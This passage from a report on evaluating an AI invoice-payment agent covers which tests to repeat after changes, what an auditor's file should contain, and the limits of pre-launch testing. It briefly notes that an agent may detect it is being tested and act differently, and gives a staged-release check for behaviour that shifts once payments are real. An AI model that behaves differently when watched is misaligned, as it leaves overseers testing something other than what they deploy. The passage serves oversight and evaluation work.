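A test result applies to the combination of model, harness, tools and records that the firm tested. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes by what the firm has to redo. If only the target or the cost of review changes, it can recalculate from the existing results. If it changes its definition of a correct result, it can regrade the saved runs, provided they contain everything the new definition needs. If the agent, its tools or the kind of work changes, it has to run the agent again. For the invoice agent this means:

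| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model version | All tests in which the model runs, on the same invoices as before plus some new ones |
| Instructions | Fault tests, and invoices to pay and to hold |
| Tool | Faults in that tool, restart tests and a check of the action register |
| Credential | Stop drill, time until revocation works, and attempts to bypass the gateway |
| Connected system | Faults in that system, reconciliation and the fallback |

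Even a small rewording of the instructions belongs on this list. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models still performed differently when the same request was phrased another way.

The overall score can also hide damage from a change. If a new model fixes ten invoices and breaks ten others, the score stays the same, but the clerks have to watch for a new set of mistakes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same task before and after a change. The firm should do the same, and look closely at any invoice that the agent used to process correctly every time and now sometimes gets wrong.

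Some changes have no clear date, such as suppliers adopting new invoice layouts or fraudsters learning what the agent accepts. The firm should therefore also repeat the main tests every three months, using recent invoices.

### What an auditor should see

An auditor needs to be able to reconstruct the decision without relying on the project team's memory. For the invoice agent, the file should contain:

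- the action register and the versions of the model, instructions, harness and tools on the day of the tests;
- the pass marks, with proof that the firm set them before the tests;
- the test invoices and how testers chose them;
- the results of all runs, including failed attempts and runs that testers excluded, with reasons;
- times and effects from the bank and the four connected systems;
- the name of the person who approved the launch, and any pass mark that person waived;
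- every change since then, with the tests that followed.

The earlier calculation about trying ten times shows why the file should include failed attempts. Without them, an auditor can't distinguish an agent that passed 59 tests on the first attempt from one that got lucky on the tenth. The auditor should also choose one payment from a stop drill and trace it from the intent log to the bank's record. If nobody can trace the payment, the rest of the file is less convincing.

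### Whether tests before launch prove enough

Tests before launch may not show how an agent will behave in use, partly because it may detect that it is being tested and act differently. The 95% confidence also applies only to invoices like those in the sample. If the firm buys a company in another country, the test results provide almost no evidence of how the agent will handle that company's invoices.

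But many of the firm's tests, such as those of the gateway and of the clerks' speed on a day without the agent, don't depend on how the agent behaves. Their results carry over to live use if the settings are the same, which the small live drill checks.

A failed test of the agent is stronger evidence than a passed one. If the agent pays twice after a restart on the test copies, there is little reason to expect it to do better with real money. Firms that skip these tests have to learn about such faults from their suppliers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes teams without good evaluations that discover problems only in live use, where fixing one failure creates others.

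The staged release can also show whether the agent's behaviour has changed. Suppose the agent handed 24 of 300 invoices to a clerk while it ran alongside staff, but only 9 of 300 once its payments were real. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The firm should return the agent to the previous stage until someone finds out why, even if none of the 300 payments was wrong.
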